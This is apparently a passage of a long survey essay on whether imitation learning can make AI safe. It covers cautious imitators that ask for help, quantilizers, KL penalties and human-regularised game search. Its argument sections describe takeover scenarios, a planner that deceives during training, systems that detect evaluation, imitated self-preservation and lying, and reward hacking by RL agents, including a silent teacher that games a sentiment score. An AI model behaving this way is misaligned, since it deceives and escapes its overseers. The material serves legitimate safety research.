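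Sutton doesn't object to starting from human knowledge. He says that prior knowledge and learning should work together, and that they have come into conflict only because researchers who favour the first tend to neglect the second. His views are therefore closer than they might seem to those of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues in *thoughts on sutton* that imitation learning is continuous with reinforcement learning and complements it. AlphaGo Master combined the two by starting from human games and then training to win.

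One obstacle to Sutton's plan is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it knew when it learns something new. Sutton calls this "totally curable", but his remedy is still a research plan. It would give each weight its own learning speed, so that most weights barely move, and regularly add new random units for the network to learn with. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to develop these ideas, and they hope to make them work together over the next couple of years.

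### Continual learning and mathematics in 2026

Byrnes and Sutton are broadly right that the weights of deployed models stay fixed. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* says that no frontier model can update its weights as it works, though researchers have begun to publish methods for doing so. Developers also have a safety reason to keep the weights fixed. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, points out that if every user's feedback changed a model, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist.

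The programming tool Cursor, which Javed mentions, is a partial exception, because its autocomplete model gets new weights based on data from large numbers of users. This is a kind of continual learning, though Javed considers it inefficient because one person can't teach the model anything specific. One commenter suggested treating a series of models as the learner, since each new version benefits from what happened to the previous ones. However, people choose the data and run the training, and there wouldn't be any people in the sealed box.

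A reader called mishka pointed to a method that Sakana AI published in February 2026, in which a separate network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of changes to a language model's weights. According to mishka, such networks can estimate the results of the first few thousand steps of training without carrying them out. This weakens Byrnes's claim that the only practical way to know the result of a long learning process is to run it. But a few thousand steps are far fewer than millions, and the model gains information that somebody had already written down. Byrnes doesn't count the method as real continual learning.

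Written memories may also achieve more than he expects. *Prosaic Continual Learning* notes that a model that runs out of context already writes a summary for the instance that continues its work, and that AI companies train their models to do this well. It predicts that such memories will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. That would help with long projects, but most of these use concepts the model already has.

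When Byrnes published his argument in March 2026, a reader replied by citing a system, announced two days earlier, that seemed to make progress much as human mathematicians do. Byrnes pointed out that it used Lean, a program that checks proofs, to decide which of its attempts were correct. This gave it an outside test of success, as AlphaGo had. The leading language models have also trained on rewards for correct answers, so the theorems they prove can't show what imitation alone would achieve.

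Byrnes also wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not yet produced useful new ways of thinking about a subject. Models have improved quickly since then, so this may not stay true. Even if models do produce such ideas, his argument about imitation could still be right, because the ideas might come from reward training. He points out, though, that people did mathematics for thousands of years without proof-checking software. Human judgement was good enough to pick out the ideas worth keeping, and Wyeth's proposal depends on an imitator being able to learn that judgement.

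## Whether a faithful imitator of humans would be safe

Wyeth's plan for imitators that learn as people do assumes that a system that behaves like a person would be about as safe as a person. The plan could fail in two ways. The copy might be inaccurate, especially in situations its demonstrator never faced, or it might be accurate, but a person in its position might be dangerous. Researchers have proved theorems about the first problem, but the second remains a matter of argument.

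### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Proofs about imitation learning usually assume that the learner can start again after a mistake. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) drops this assumption. Its example is an AI that imitates a sales representative who emails clients. The AI can't restart a relationship with a real client, and no simulation could anticipate everything clients will need.

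Their imitator never completely stops training. It keeps many models of the demonstrator, each of which gives a probability for every action she might take. It also gives each model a weight that rises or falls with how well the model predicts her choices. Before acting, it sets aside the models with very low weights and gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining model gives it. When those models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

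Suppose it is imitating a bank clerk who approves or rejects payments, and two models of her remain:

| | Approve | Reject | Ask the clerk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 90% | 10% | |
| Model B | 60% | 40% | |
| The imitator | 60% | 10% | 30% |

If model A is correct, the clerk approves 90% of the payments she is asked about, so she and the imitator together approve 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 87% of payments and reject 13%. An imitator that averaged the models with equal weight would reject 25%.

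As long as the correct model is still under consideration, the imitator is never more likely to take an action by itself than the demonstrator would be. Asking her can raise the action's total probability by at most a factor of one plus the probability of asking. That factor is 1.3 here and can't exceed 2 for any single decision. If the clerk would never approve a certain kind of payment, the imitator never approves it either, even if a wrong model predicts that she usually would.

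The imitator learns only when it asks the clerk. If both models start with a weight of 50% and the clerk rejects the first payment she is asked about, model A's weight falls to 20%. After four rejections in a row, the weight is about 0.4%.

A setting called $\alpha$ determines when the imitator eliminates a model. It keeps a model whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. With $\alpha=0.01$, four rejections eliminate model A. From then on the imitator copies model B and never asks again, so if the clerk had met four bad payments by chance, the imitator would never correct its mistake. A smaller $\alpha$ makes this mistake less likely, but the imitator asks more questions.

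Cohen and colleagues tested the design in a simulated travel agency, where an employee chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. For each restaurant, she decides whether it should have each of four features, such as a Michelin star, with probabilities that depend on the client. There are $3^{12}$, or about 531,000, possible models of her. A client leaves once the recommendations amount to strong evidence that someone is ignoring that client's tastes.

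Over 20 runs of about 12,300 recommendations each, the imitator asked the employee to make an average of 487 recommendations per run, and no client left. The imitator was often very cautious. For example, after 1,000 steps of one run, the employee would have chosen a particular combination of features for one client 22% of the time, but the imitator assigned it a probability of only 11% because one of the remaining models did.

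### What the theorems guarantee

Let $q_t$ be the probability that the imitator asks for help at step $t$, $|A|$ the number of available actions and $w$ the weight that the correct model had at the start. Cohen and colleagues proved that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t q_t^3\Big]\le s,\qquad s=\frac{|A|}{\alpha^{3}}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

Since the total is finite, questions must become rarer, though they may never stop. With probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, the correct model always remains among those the imitator considers, and in that case the imitator's own choices converge to the demonstrator's.

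The main safety result concerns any event $B$ that might happen in the first $t$ steps. If $P_d(B)$ is the probability of the event when the demonstrator makes every decision, the probability that it happens under the imitator while the correct model remains is at most

$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log\dfrac{t^2 s}{27P_d(B)}-3\log\log\Big(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3P_d(B)^{1/3}}\Big)\right)^{3}}.$$

This bound shrinks towards zero as the event becomes less likely under the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues argue that such a guarantee is better suited to preventing disasters than a limit on average losses. People keep the worst events extremely unlikely, and if a person would never do something, there may be an arbitrarily good reason not to do it.

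However, the bound falls very slowly. With the bank clerk's two actions, two equally weighted models and $\alpha=0.01$, $s$ is 120 million. Over 100 decisions, the bound drops below 100% only for events that the clerk would cause with probability below about $10^{-4600}$. The theorem shows that protection is possible in principle, but gives no usable safety margin. In practice, the imitator may do far better than the theorems guarantee. If all the models in the travel agency started with equal weights, the limit on questions was about $2\times10^{50}$, and the imitator asked fewer than 500.

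The results also depend on several assumptions. One of the models has to describe the demonstrator exactly, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. The designers have to set $\alpha$ well below the correct model's starting weight, which they can only estimate. The demonstrator has to be available whenever the imitator asks. The safety result also requires the demonstrator and the rest of the world to react to an action in the same way whether she or the imitator chose it. This assumption would fail if, for example, a client left on discovering that a machine wrote the emails.

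In theory, the imitator could consider every program that runs within a certain time and give shorter programs more weight. But no computer could run a realistic version of this, and the bounds would be enormous. If the correct model's starting weight is ten times smaller, $\alpha$ has to be ten times smaller to keep the same risk of losing the model, which makes $s$ about 10,000 times larger. A model that takes 100 bits to describe would multiply $s$ by around $10^{120}$, and a model of a person would take far more bits. A long initial period in which the demonstrator makes every decision would help if it quickly ruled out most of the wrong models.

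The theorem applies to every unlikely event, including good ones. If a scientist would almost never make a certain discovery, her cautious imitator would probably not make it either.

### The argument that a good copy would not take over

Cohen and Hutter (2025) give a less technical reason for optimism in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had that control. A system that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person in both respects. An advanced imitator should be a good one, so it probably wouldn't do this.

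The argument depends on what a system is trained to do. A system trained by RL might understand what people want and still do something else, because it chooses actions for their reward. An imitator is trained only to work out what a person would do. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who predicts a catastrophe from imitation has to explain in detail how such a system would act so unlike a person. They want regulators to restrict AI that plans over the long term, but not to apply the same rules to imitators.

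Their claim covers only extinction after a total loss of human control, not fraud, war or dictatorship, all of which have plenty of human precedents.

### Planners inside the imitator

Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that a faithful imitator would not be safe. Most of these arguments describe how part of the imitator might take control of the whole system for its own purposes.

Yudkowsky made one of these arguments in a 2023 tweet, writing that if you can simulate a person reasoning from ends to means, "somewhere inside you is the ability to do math and means-end reasoning". In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction, the imitator must contain a subroutine that can plan, and this subroutine will probably discover that controlling humanity is the best way to achieve its ends, so it will try to do that.

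Cohen and Hutter accept that the imitator would be able to plan, but deny that this would lead to a takeover. A planning subroutine takes a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of what the actions do, and returns a plan. If an imitator is predicting how an engineer would manufacture computers, the subroutine might work out which emails she would send, but no computers get made unless something sends those emails. Cohen and Hutter also say that predicting people requires only human planning, which is fairly good but somewhat lazy, and would not use every available resource.

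The distinction between making a plan and carrying it out is a strong reply to Yudkowsky's argument as stated. It is less useful once a company gives the imitator an email account and tells it to act for the engineer, because the imitator will carry out the plan. Safety then depends on whether the plan is one a person would follow. At that stage the case for safety relies on Cohen and Hutter's point about lazy planning, which rests on an intuition about what a trained network would contain.

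The second argument comes from *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, a 2016 essay by Christiano. He thought the argument might be right but was unlikely to apply to real systems. Cohen and Hutter restate it roughly as follows. A good predictor considers many explanations of its data and gives simpler ones more weight. Some explanations involve another world, where intelligent beings realise that a predictor elsewhere might be simulating them. These beings broadcast randomly chosen sequences of human behaviour, one of which happens to match the predictor's data exactly. At an important moment, they broadcast something no human would do. If the predictor gives this explanation enough weight, it copies the false behaviour, and the beings gain influence over our world.

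Cohen and Hutter reply that a simpler explanation fits the same data. The beings would choose sequences from worlds that are important and easy to exploit, but the predictor could assume that its data came from such a world without assuming any beings. Suppose picking out human behaviour on Earth from all the important worlds takes 200 bits of description. Both explanations need those 200 bits, because the beings also have to find the right sequence by luck. If defining an important world directly takes another 40 bits, but describing beings who would broadcast from one takes 60, the explanation with the beings gets about a millionth of the other's weight.

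The reply is convincing about the 200 bits, which Cohen and Hutter say Christiano's informal introduction had overlooked. But I made up the figures of 40 and 60 for the comparison, and nobody knows the true ones. If describing the beings took 20 bits instead, their explanation would get a million times more weight than the other.

Cohen and Hutter add that if the explanation with the beings were simpler, people should also believe it about their own lives. That makes the argument look absurd, but it doesn't show which description is shorter.

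The third argument is about deception during training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) argued that a network might behave well in training only to protect a different goal. Cohen and Hutter adapt this argument to imitation. A harmless network would simulate people and report what they would do. Another network might contain a planner that has its own goal and knows developers will alter it if its output doesn't look human. The planner would predict accurately during training to preserve its goal, then act on that goal after deployment. Both networks would do equally well in training, so the developers couldn't tell from the scores which one they had.

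Cohen and Hutter object that the original examples involve reinforcement learning, so they provide little evidence about imitation. In addition, Hubinger and colleagues argued only that deception might happen.

Cohen and Hutter's second objection is that the planner would have to treat itself as part of a computer on Earth that will still exist after the next training update. A planner that helps to predict people only has to understand its effects within one short computation, so training gives it no reason to consider anything later. This is plausible for a network that learns only to predict. However, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, cite evidence that AI systems can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. This shows that AI systems can acquire the necessary knowledge, but many of these systems have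 also had reward training, so it doesn't refute Cohen and Hutter's claim about networks that learn only to predict.

Their third objection is that training would gradually remove the planner. During training, the planner's only useful job is to approve the simulation's output every time, and a component that approves everything could do the same. Training should therefore simplify the planner or reuse its parameters for something more useful. They compare this to a network that learns to recognise both pictures and music, then gradually gets worse at music when it is trained only on pictures.

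This is the least certain of the three objections. Gradient descent changes a parameter only if a small change would affect the network's performance. If the planner's approval is firm enough, small changes to it might not affect performance, so it could survive unless something else in training favoured simpler networks. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that this objection depends on the network's design and is not conclusive.

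Cohen and Hutter answer three other arguments. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that the part of a predictor that directs its attention might seize resources to predict better. They reply that this part would have no reason to see its choices as affecting anything outside the computation. David Krueger argued in 2019 that doing a task optimally is often a simpler idea than doing it as a person would. They reply that human data contain no examples of anyone taking over the world to be sure of finishing a task. Gwern Branwen's 2022 story suggests that an imitator might come to see itself as the superintelligence in a story and act like it. They reply that a human author couldn't write a plan that would really work.

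### People with unusual power

In an online discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, a commenter called Matthew agreed with the conclusion but found the main argument weak. The commenter argued that no human has taken over the world because no human has been able to, so we have "zero data" on what people would do if they could, and a faithful imitator with that power might use it.

Another participant replied that few people want that much power. They argued that somebody with $10 million has little reason to risk it for a chance at $10 trillion, and that a good imitator would be equally cautious. Matthew agreed that the risk would deter people but disagreed that few want that much power. He would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent, provided they could keep and spend it. He expected imitators to be safe mainly because they wouldn't be very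 powerful.

Matthew's objection leaves Cohen and Hutter's argument stronger on the risk of extinction than on the risk of tyranny. It seriously weakens the first half of the argument, because humans can be dictators. It weakens the second half less, because even most people who want to rule others want them alive.

Developers could choose their demonstrators carefully. *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online essay on an earlier version of the idea, proposes recording households of happy, cooperative people as they work at a computer. Developers would then run many fast imitations of these people, which might be able to stop anyone from building dangerous AI.

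But good behaviour in a comfortable house is limited evidence of how somebody would behave while policing the world. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a comparison between a person and a badly designed AI that has passed tests only on "a very narrow distribution of inputs". Commenters on the essay suggested that an imitation might invent childhood memories, later realise they were false, and panic as a person might. They also suggested that it might work out that it was managing other imitations and develop ambitions of its own.

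The essay's author thought such problems were minor compared with the usual dangers of AI, because well-adjusted people wouldn't kill everyone however strange their situation became. The author also described a version of the imitator that hands a decision back to real people when it expects to learn a lot from their choice. That would help in unfamiliar situations, but nobody would have tested how those people decide under such conditions.

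### Copies that are nearly right

Krueger defended a different worry in the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*. He said neural networks often seem to learn through sudden insights, which they refine later. An imitator might therefore learn to plan before it learned how people limit their plans, and be dangerous in between. He called the reply that human data rule out ruthless planning "a very good argument" but was unsure how decisive it was. The reply depends on the learner quickly discarding any explanation that doesn't fit the data. Cohen's mathematical imitator does this, but a partly trained network may not.

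The essay also argues that a moderately inaccurate model of human values would be fairly harmless. An imitator with slightly wrong values would still pursue them in a human way, whereas a system that optimises a slightly wrong goal may push it to an extreme. Complete indifference to human life would be a very large error for something trained to predict people. The argument seems right for situations that resemble the training data. In new situations, an imitator can be confidently wrong, and a design that asks for help only when its models disagree does not protect against a mistake they all make.

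One critic of the essay thought dangerous AI would arrive before safe imitators because it could work with less understanding of people. A chess program doesn't need to understand people, and a self-driving car needs only a rough idea of them, but a safe imitator has to get their values and judgement right, along with many quirks that don't matter for the task. The author answered that an AI would need to understand people's strategic thinking in detail to take over the world, so it would need about the same knowledge as a safe imitator. The critic replied that an AI might be able to kill everyone without understanding people that well. If the critic is right, imitation could be safe but come too late to prevent the dangers of other methods.

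### Copying human drives

Even an accurate copy may have unwelcome human traits. Bengio and colleagues, who include Cohen, warn that language models trained to predict text may learn to imitate drives such as self-preservation in ways that nobody intended or controls. People lie to keep their jobs and resist threats to their lives, so a system that predicts them well has to represent this behaviour and may reproduce it when acting in their place. Bengio and colleagues think training on people's ratings makes the problem worse, because it rewards outputs for their effect on the raters. Cohen's two positions are compatible, since an imitator could deceive people or resist being switched off without causing extinction.

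Their alternative, Scientist AI, is designed to predict agents without being one. Its central component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that statements in ordinary language are true. Suppose a manager who fears for her job reports that a project is going well. An imitator in her position would write the same report. The Predictor would instead estimate how likely it is that the project is going well, given what she wrote and why she might have written it.

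The Predictor should also have no incentive to influence what happens after it answers. Its developers would train it to remove inconsistencies from its beliefs, and never on the real-world results of its answers, so training would not reward a prediction for changing events in its favour. Bengio and colleagues give what they call semi-formal arguments for its accuracy and safety, which depend on the trained Predictor coming close to ideal Bayesian reasoning.

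A system designed to predict what is true, rather than what people would say, could exceed human performance. But many tasks also require choosing actions. Bengio and colleagues would leave those choices to separate code that people can inspect, and use the Predictor to check them. If that code compared thousands of plans and picked the one most likely to succeed, the system would again be optimising for a goal, and safety would depend on the Predictor detecting every dangerous plan.

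### Beyond the behaviour anyone has shown

Cohen and Hutter's argument applies to a system that people can't distinguish from a human. Proposals for superhuman imitation deliberately drop this condition by running a copy for much longer than a human lifetime or by combining thousands of copies. Nobody has observed a person in either situation, so there is no human behaviour to compare with the copy's. If thinking for a very long time would change what a person cares about, as Christiano feared, it would also change what a perfect copy of that person cares about.

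Asking for help also becomes harder as an imitator speeds up. If it needs the demonstrator for 1% of its decisions and she takes her usual time over each, she can keep up only if it decides at most 100 times as fast as she does. At 1,000 times her speed, it would have to wait for her most of the time or act without her. It would also sooner reach unfamiliar situations, where it would need her more often.

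The argument also does not cover an imitator that developers later train for reward, even if they penalise it for moving away from the behaviour it copied, as *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) warns.

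## Adding a limited amount of optimisation to an imitator

An imitator that also pursued a reward, within limits, might outperform the people it copies while still acting much as they would. How safe this is depends on what the limits measure and how strict they are. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one of the simplest designs, the quantilizer, in 2015.

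### The quantilizer

A quantilizer starts with a probability for every action, such as the chance that a person would take it. It ranks the actions by an estimate of how well each serves a goal and keeps the best-ranked fraction $q$ of the total probability. It then picks at random from the remaining actions, still favouring those that people take more often. At $q=1$ it is a plain imitator. As $q$ approaches 0, it becomes an optimiser that chooses only among actions a person might take.

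MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Suppose a human trader chooses among four kinds of trade with the probabilities in the third column:

| Choice | Expected profit | Human | $q=0.1$ | $q=0.01$ | Maximiser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine trade | 1 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Well-researched trade | 2 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
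| Exceptionally good trade | 5 | 9.9% | 99% | 90% | 0% |
| Manipulation that could crash the market | 20 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |

With $q=0.1$, the average profit rises from 1.7 to 5.2 and manipulation becomes ten times as likely. With $q=0.01$, the average profit rises further, to 6.5, but all the extra profit comes from manipulation.

The limit on harm follows from how the quantilizer picks its actions. Let $D(a)$ be the probability that the human takes action $a$, and $Q(a)$ the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The actions it keeps have a total probability of $q$, so it divides their probabilities by $q$ to make them add up to 1. Every other action gets zero, and an action on the borderline may keep only part of its probability. So $Q(a)\le D(a)/q$ for every action. If $c(a)\ge 0$ is the harm that action $a$ does, then

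$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

If a person has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. The design's main attraction is that this bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score.

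Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, pointed out that the bound applies only to harm, not to the balance of harm and benefit. Suppose half of a doctor's habits help patients in ways the goal ignores, and the other half do equal harm. These hidden effects cancel out on average, but a quantilizer might keep only the harmful half. Carey proved that if the goal can leave out unlimited benefits as well as unlimited harms, pure imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

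### What it gains, and what happens when it acts repeatedly

In the invented chess position from the first section, club players choose a sacrifice 30% of the time and win 53% of their games. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ that ranks the moves correctly always plays the sacrifice and wins 60%. It never plays the third move, which would win 75%, because no player considers it. If one player in 10,000 did, the quantilizer would play it only 1% of the time, because the limit that makes it unlikely to choose rare disastrous actions also applies to rare good ones.

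Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. Suppose a harmful scheme takes three steps, and a person who has reached each step takes it 1% of the time. She completes the scheme one time in a million. If each step ranks highest when it comes up, a quantilizer that applies $q=0.01$ at every step completes the scheme every time. The risk also grows over separate decisions. If a person has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster in each of 10,000 decisions, she has about a 1% chance of causing at least one, while the quantilizer's chance could be as high as 63%.

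The designer could instead apply the quantilizer once, to complete plans, which would keep the probability of the three-step scheme at one in 10,000. But then a sequence of 100 decisions can become at most 100 times as likely as it was for the person. That averages to a factor of less than 1.05 per decision, which leaves little room to improve on the person's performance.

A quantilizer might also get round its limits by handing the task to a maximiser. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will rarely do this if people would find it bizarre. This protection is weaker if the people it imitates often delegate their work to optimising software.

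Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. The quantilizers were networks trained to imitate the highest-scoring fraction of recorded human attempts. One task was to make a one-legged robot hop forward, but the reward measured how far it leaned, so an RL agent learned to lean until it fell over. In a pinball game, another RL agent trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely.

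The quantilizers achieved more of what the designer wanted than the RL agents did in all three tasks. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ also clearly beat the imitator at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Keeping only the best attempts also leaves less data to learn from, since 1% of the 3,835 hopping attempts is about 38.

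### Best-of-n and the KL penalty

In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, a contributor said that training a quantilizer was an open problem. But a close substitute is easy to build. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ actions from an imitator, scores them and takes the best. An action can be chosen only if it is among the samples, and the chance of that is at most $n$ times its probability under the imitator. Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit on harm as a quantilizer with $q=0.01$.

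Researchers usually measure how far such a system has moved from the imitator by the KL divergence. If $\pi_0$ is the imitator and $\pi$ the new system, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\right].$$

Divergence from the imitator is measured in nats. A perfect copy has a divergence of zero. If every action the system takes is ten times as likely as it was under the imitator, the divergence is $\log 10$, or about 2.3 nats.

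Many papers had given the divergence of best-of-$n$ as exactly $\log n-(n-1)/n$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is only an upper limit. The formula gives 3.6 nats for $n=100$, but if an imitator has only two answers, one good and one bad, and gives them equally often, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.7 nats, for any number of samples. They also proved that the chosen answer beats a single sample at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, or 99% for 100 samples, so further samples soon add little by this measure. But the comparison uses the same score that picked the answer, and a flawed score would favour a flawed answer.

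RL can include the divergence as a penalty. The system then solves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution is

$$\pi^*(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\lambda}.$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as updating a belief. The imitator's probabilities are the starting belief about what to do, and the reward is the evidence. In the chess position, with the chance of winning as the reward, $\lambda=0.1$ raises the probability of the sacrifice from 30% to 54%, and $\lambda=0.02$ raises it to 98%. The third move stays at zero because no reward can raise a probability of zero.

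A limit on the KL divergence protects against disasters much less than a quantilizer does, because it restricts an average over actions rather than each action. If a person causes a disaster one time in a million, a system within 3.6 nats of that person can still have a 30% chance of causing one. Best-of-100 can reach the same divergence, but its chance of disaster is at most one in 10,000. A KL penalty does limit each action if the total reward is bounded. For example, with a total reward between 0 and 1 and $\lambda=0.2$, no action becomes more than $e^{5}$, or 148, times as likely. But if the system can earn up to 1 at each of ten steps, the limit for the whole sequence is $e^{50}$, which is too high to give any protection.

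### Search that stays close to human play

The penalty has worked well in games. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, added a small search of 50 simulations per move to networks that imitate human players. They used AlphaGo Zero's search formula but took $P$ from these networks. The constant $c$ then acts like the strength of a KL penalty. A larger $c$ keeps the search closer to human play and gives less weight to estimates of who is winning.

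Adding search had made Maia worse at predicting people in its designers' tests. Jacob and colleagues kept the search closer to the imitator and got the opposite result:

| Players | Moves predicted by the imitator | With search, at the best setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% |
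| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% |

With suitable settings, the versions with search also won more than 85% of their games against the imitators. Adding search could therefore make an imitator both stronger and more like people, probably because people look ahead too. In chess, search improved predictions more for stronger players, as we would expect if they plan more deeply.

The imitators played at a temperature of 1 in these games, so they made many random mistakes and were fairly easy to beat. Jacob and colleagues did not test the programs against people, but judged from Lichess ratings that the strongest Maia plays below the level of the players it copies, except in very fast games. Maia's designers, however, had reported that every version plays above that level. A little search might close the gap between Maia and the players it copies.

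In Diplomacy, playing like a person is useful in itself. Seven players compete for territory and give their orders at the same time, and they can hardly win without cooperating. In the version that researchers used, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves. With a fairly strong penalty, the search predicted human moves as well as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much in games against six copies of the imitator. With a weak penalty, it scored about 5% more than a search with no penalty and also predicted human moves better.

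In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) combined this search with self-play to train two versions of a program called Diplodocus. During planning, the program models the other players as departing from human habits to varying degrees. It chooses its own move with only a very weak penalty for departing from those habits, so it predicts fairly human play from others while mostly playing to win.

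The researchers ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and the people didn't know which player was the program. An equal share of the score would have been 14%. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%, and ranked first and third by Elo among those who played at least five games. DORA, a program trained by self-play without human data, averaged 13% and ranked 32nd of 43, although it was superhuman in a two-player version of the game.

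Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too large to conclude that Diplodocus is better than the best people. But three experts who reviewed the games without knowing which program was which each chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

Another program began as an imitator, but this was not enough to keep its moves human. They became less and less so as it trained by self-play without a penalty for departing from human play. The version of Diplodocus with the stronger penalty improved its score and remained good at predicting people.

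These results are good evidence that a limited amount of optimisation can make an imitator stronger. They are a weak test of safety, because the reward was the game score, which the designers wanted the programs to maximise. The imitators had also learned from large collections of games similar to the ones they later played.

### What an imitator can't rule out

Cohen and colleagues examined what happens when the reward is flawed and the situation is new. Their argument starts from the difference between a person and her imitator. Suppose a bank clerk would never forge a signature, but her imitator gives forgery a 1% chance in a kind of case it has never seen. A system that always forges in such a case has a divergence of only $\log 100$, or about 4.6 nats, from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the clerk.

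They proved that this can happen even with an ideal imitator that considers every program that could describe the demonstrators and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that describes how a person behaves, there is a slightly longer one that describes the same behaviour until some event happens for the first time, and reward-seeking behaviour after that. Both programs make the same predictions until the event happens, so no amount of data from before the event can distinguish them.

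If the longer program needs 20 more bits, it keeps at least about a millionth of the shorter one's weight. An RL system can therefore wait for the event and then seek reward without restraint, and its total KL divergence from the imitator will be at most about 14 nats, whether it continues for an hour or for years. The divergence is this small only if both the event and the new behaviour are easy to describe. The first chance to email the White House might be such an event, and "get as much reward as possible" is a very short description of the new behaviour.

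More training data doesn't help much. Cohen and colleagues proved that, as data accumulate, the simplest event that hasn't happened yet gets more complicated extraordinarily slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

No computer can run this ideal imitator, and a real network may weigh possibilities differently. The theorem shows that a dangerous policy exists within the limit, but a particular RL system might not find it. Cohen and colleagues therefore tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text.

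One copy of Mixtral played a student in a conversation, and an RL agent that started from the same model played the teacher. The agent earned reward when another program judged the student's replies to be positive in tone. The researchers gave the agent a fixed KL budget for the 256-token conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned a neutral 0.5. The agent also removed the blank lines between turns, which made room for more turns.

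Most of the divergence from Mixtral came in the first few turns. Once the conversation contained several silences, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With the smaller budget of 10 nats, the agent went silent only some of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of conversations and rated the original model's teaching better than the agent's 85% of the time with the smaller budget and 89% with the larger.

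If 10 nats are enough to make a behaviour certain, its probability under the imitator is at least about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would stay silent after a student said "I didn't want to bother you". So the agent was probably further from real people than from the imitator. But this is a guess, because Cohen and colleagues didn't measure how real teachers behave.

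They also found that longer conversations with the same total budget contained at least as large a share of silences, although the divergence per token was lower. Behaviour can therefore change completely even when the average divergence per token is low.

The budgets were large compared with best-of-$n$ sampling, which would need around 60,000 samples before its limit reached 10 nats, and over a billion before it reached 20. The silent teacher was also harmless, and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward. The experiment therefore supports the claim that RL can amplify simple behaviour that people rarely show, but not the claim that seeking reward is one of the simple behaviours an imitator can't rule out.

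### Using a more cautious imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose measuring a system's divergence from the cautious imitator described in the previous section, which asks for help when its models of the demonstrator disagree. Suppose one model gives forgery a 0% chance and another gives it 20%. An imitator that averages the two gives it 10%, so a system can forge every time with a divergence of 2.3 nats. The cautious imitator uses the lower figure, so forging makes the divergence infinite.

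As long as this imitator has not wrongly eliminated the correct model, it never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. A system that stays within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

This repairs the error in the imitator, but the KL limit is still loose. A limit of 10 nats easily allows an action that a person would take one time in a million. The guarantee is strongest for actions the demonstrator would never take.

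The system must also stop and ask a person when no action fits its budget. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for a large language model. Training several models and comparing them might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on that where there is a risk of catastrophe, because all the models might overlook the same possibility. They expect the method to allow "decently-superhuman performance" at best.

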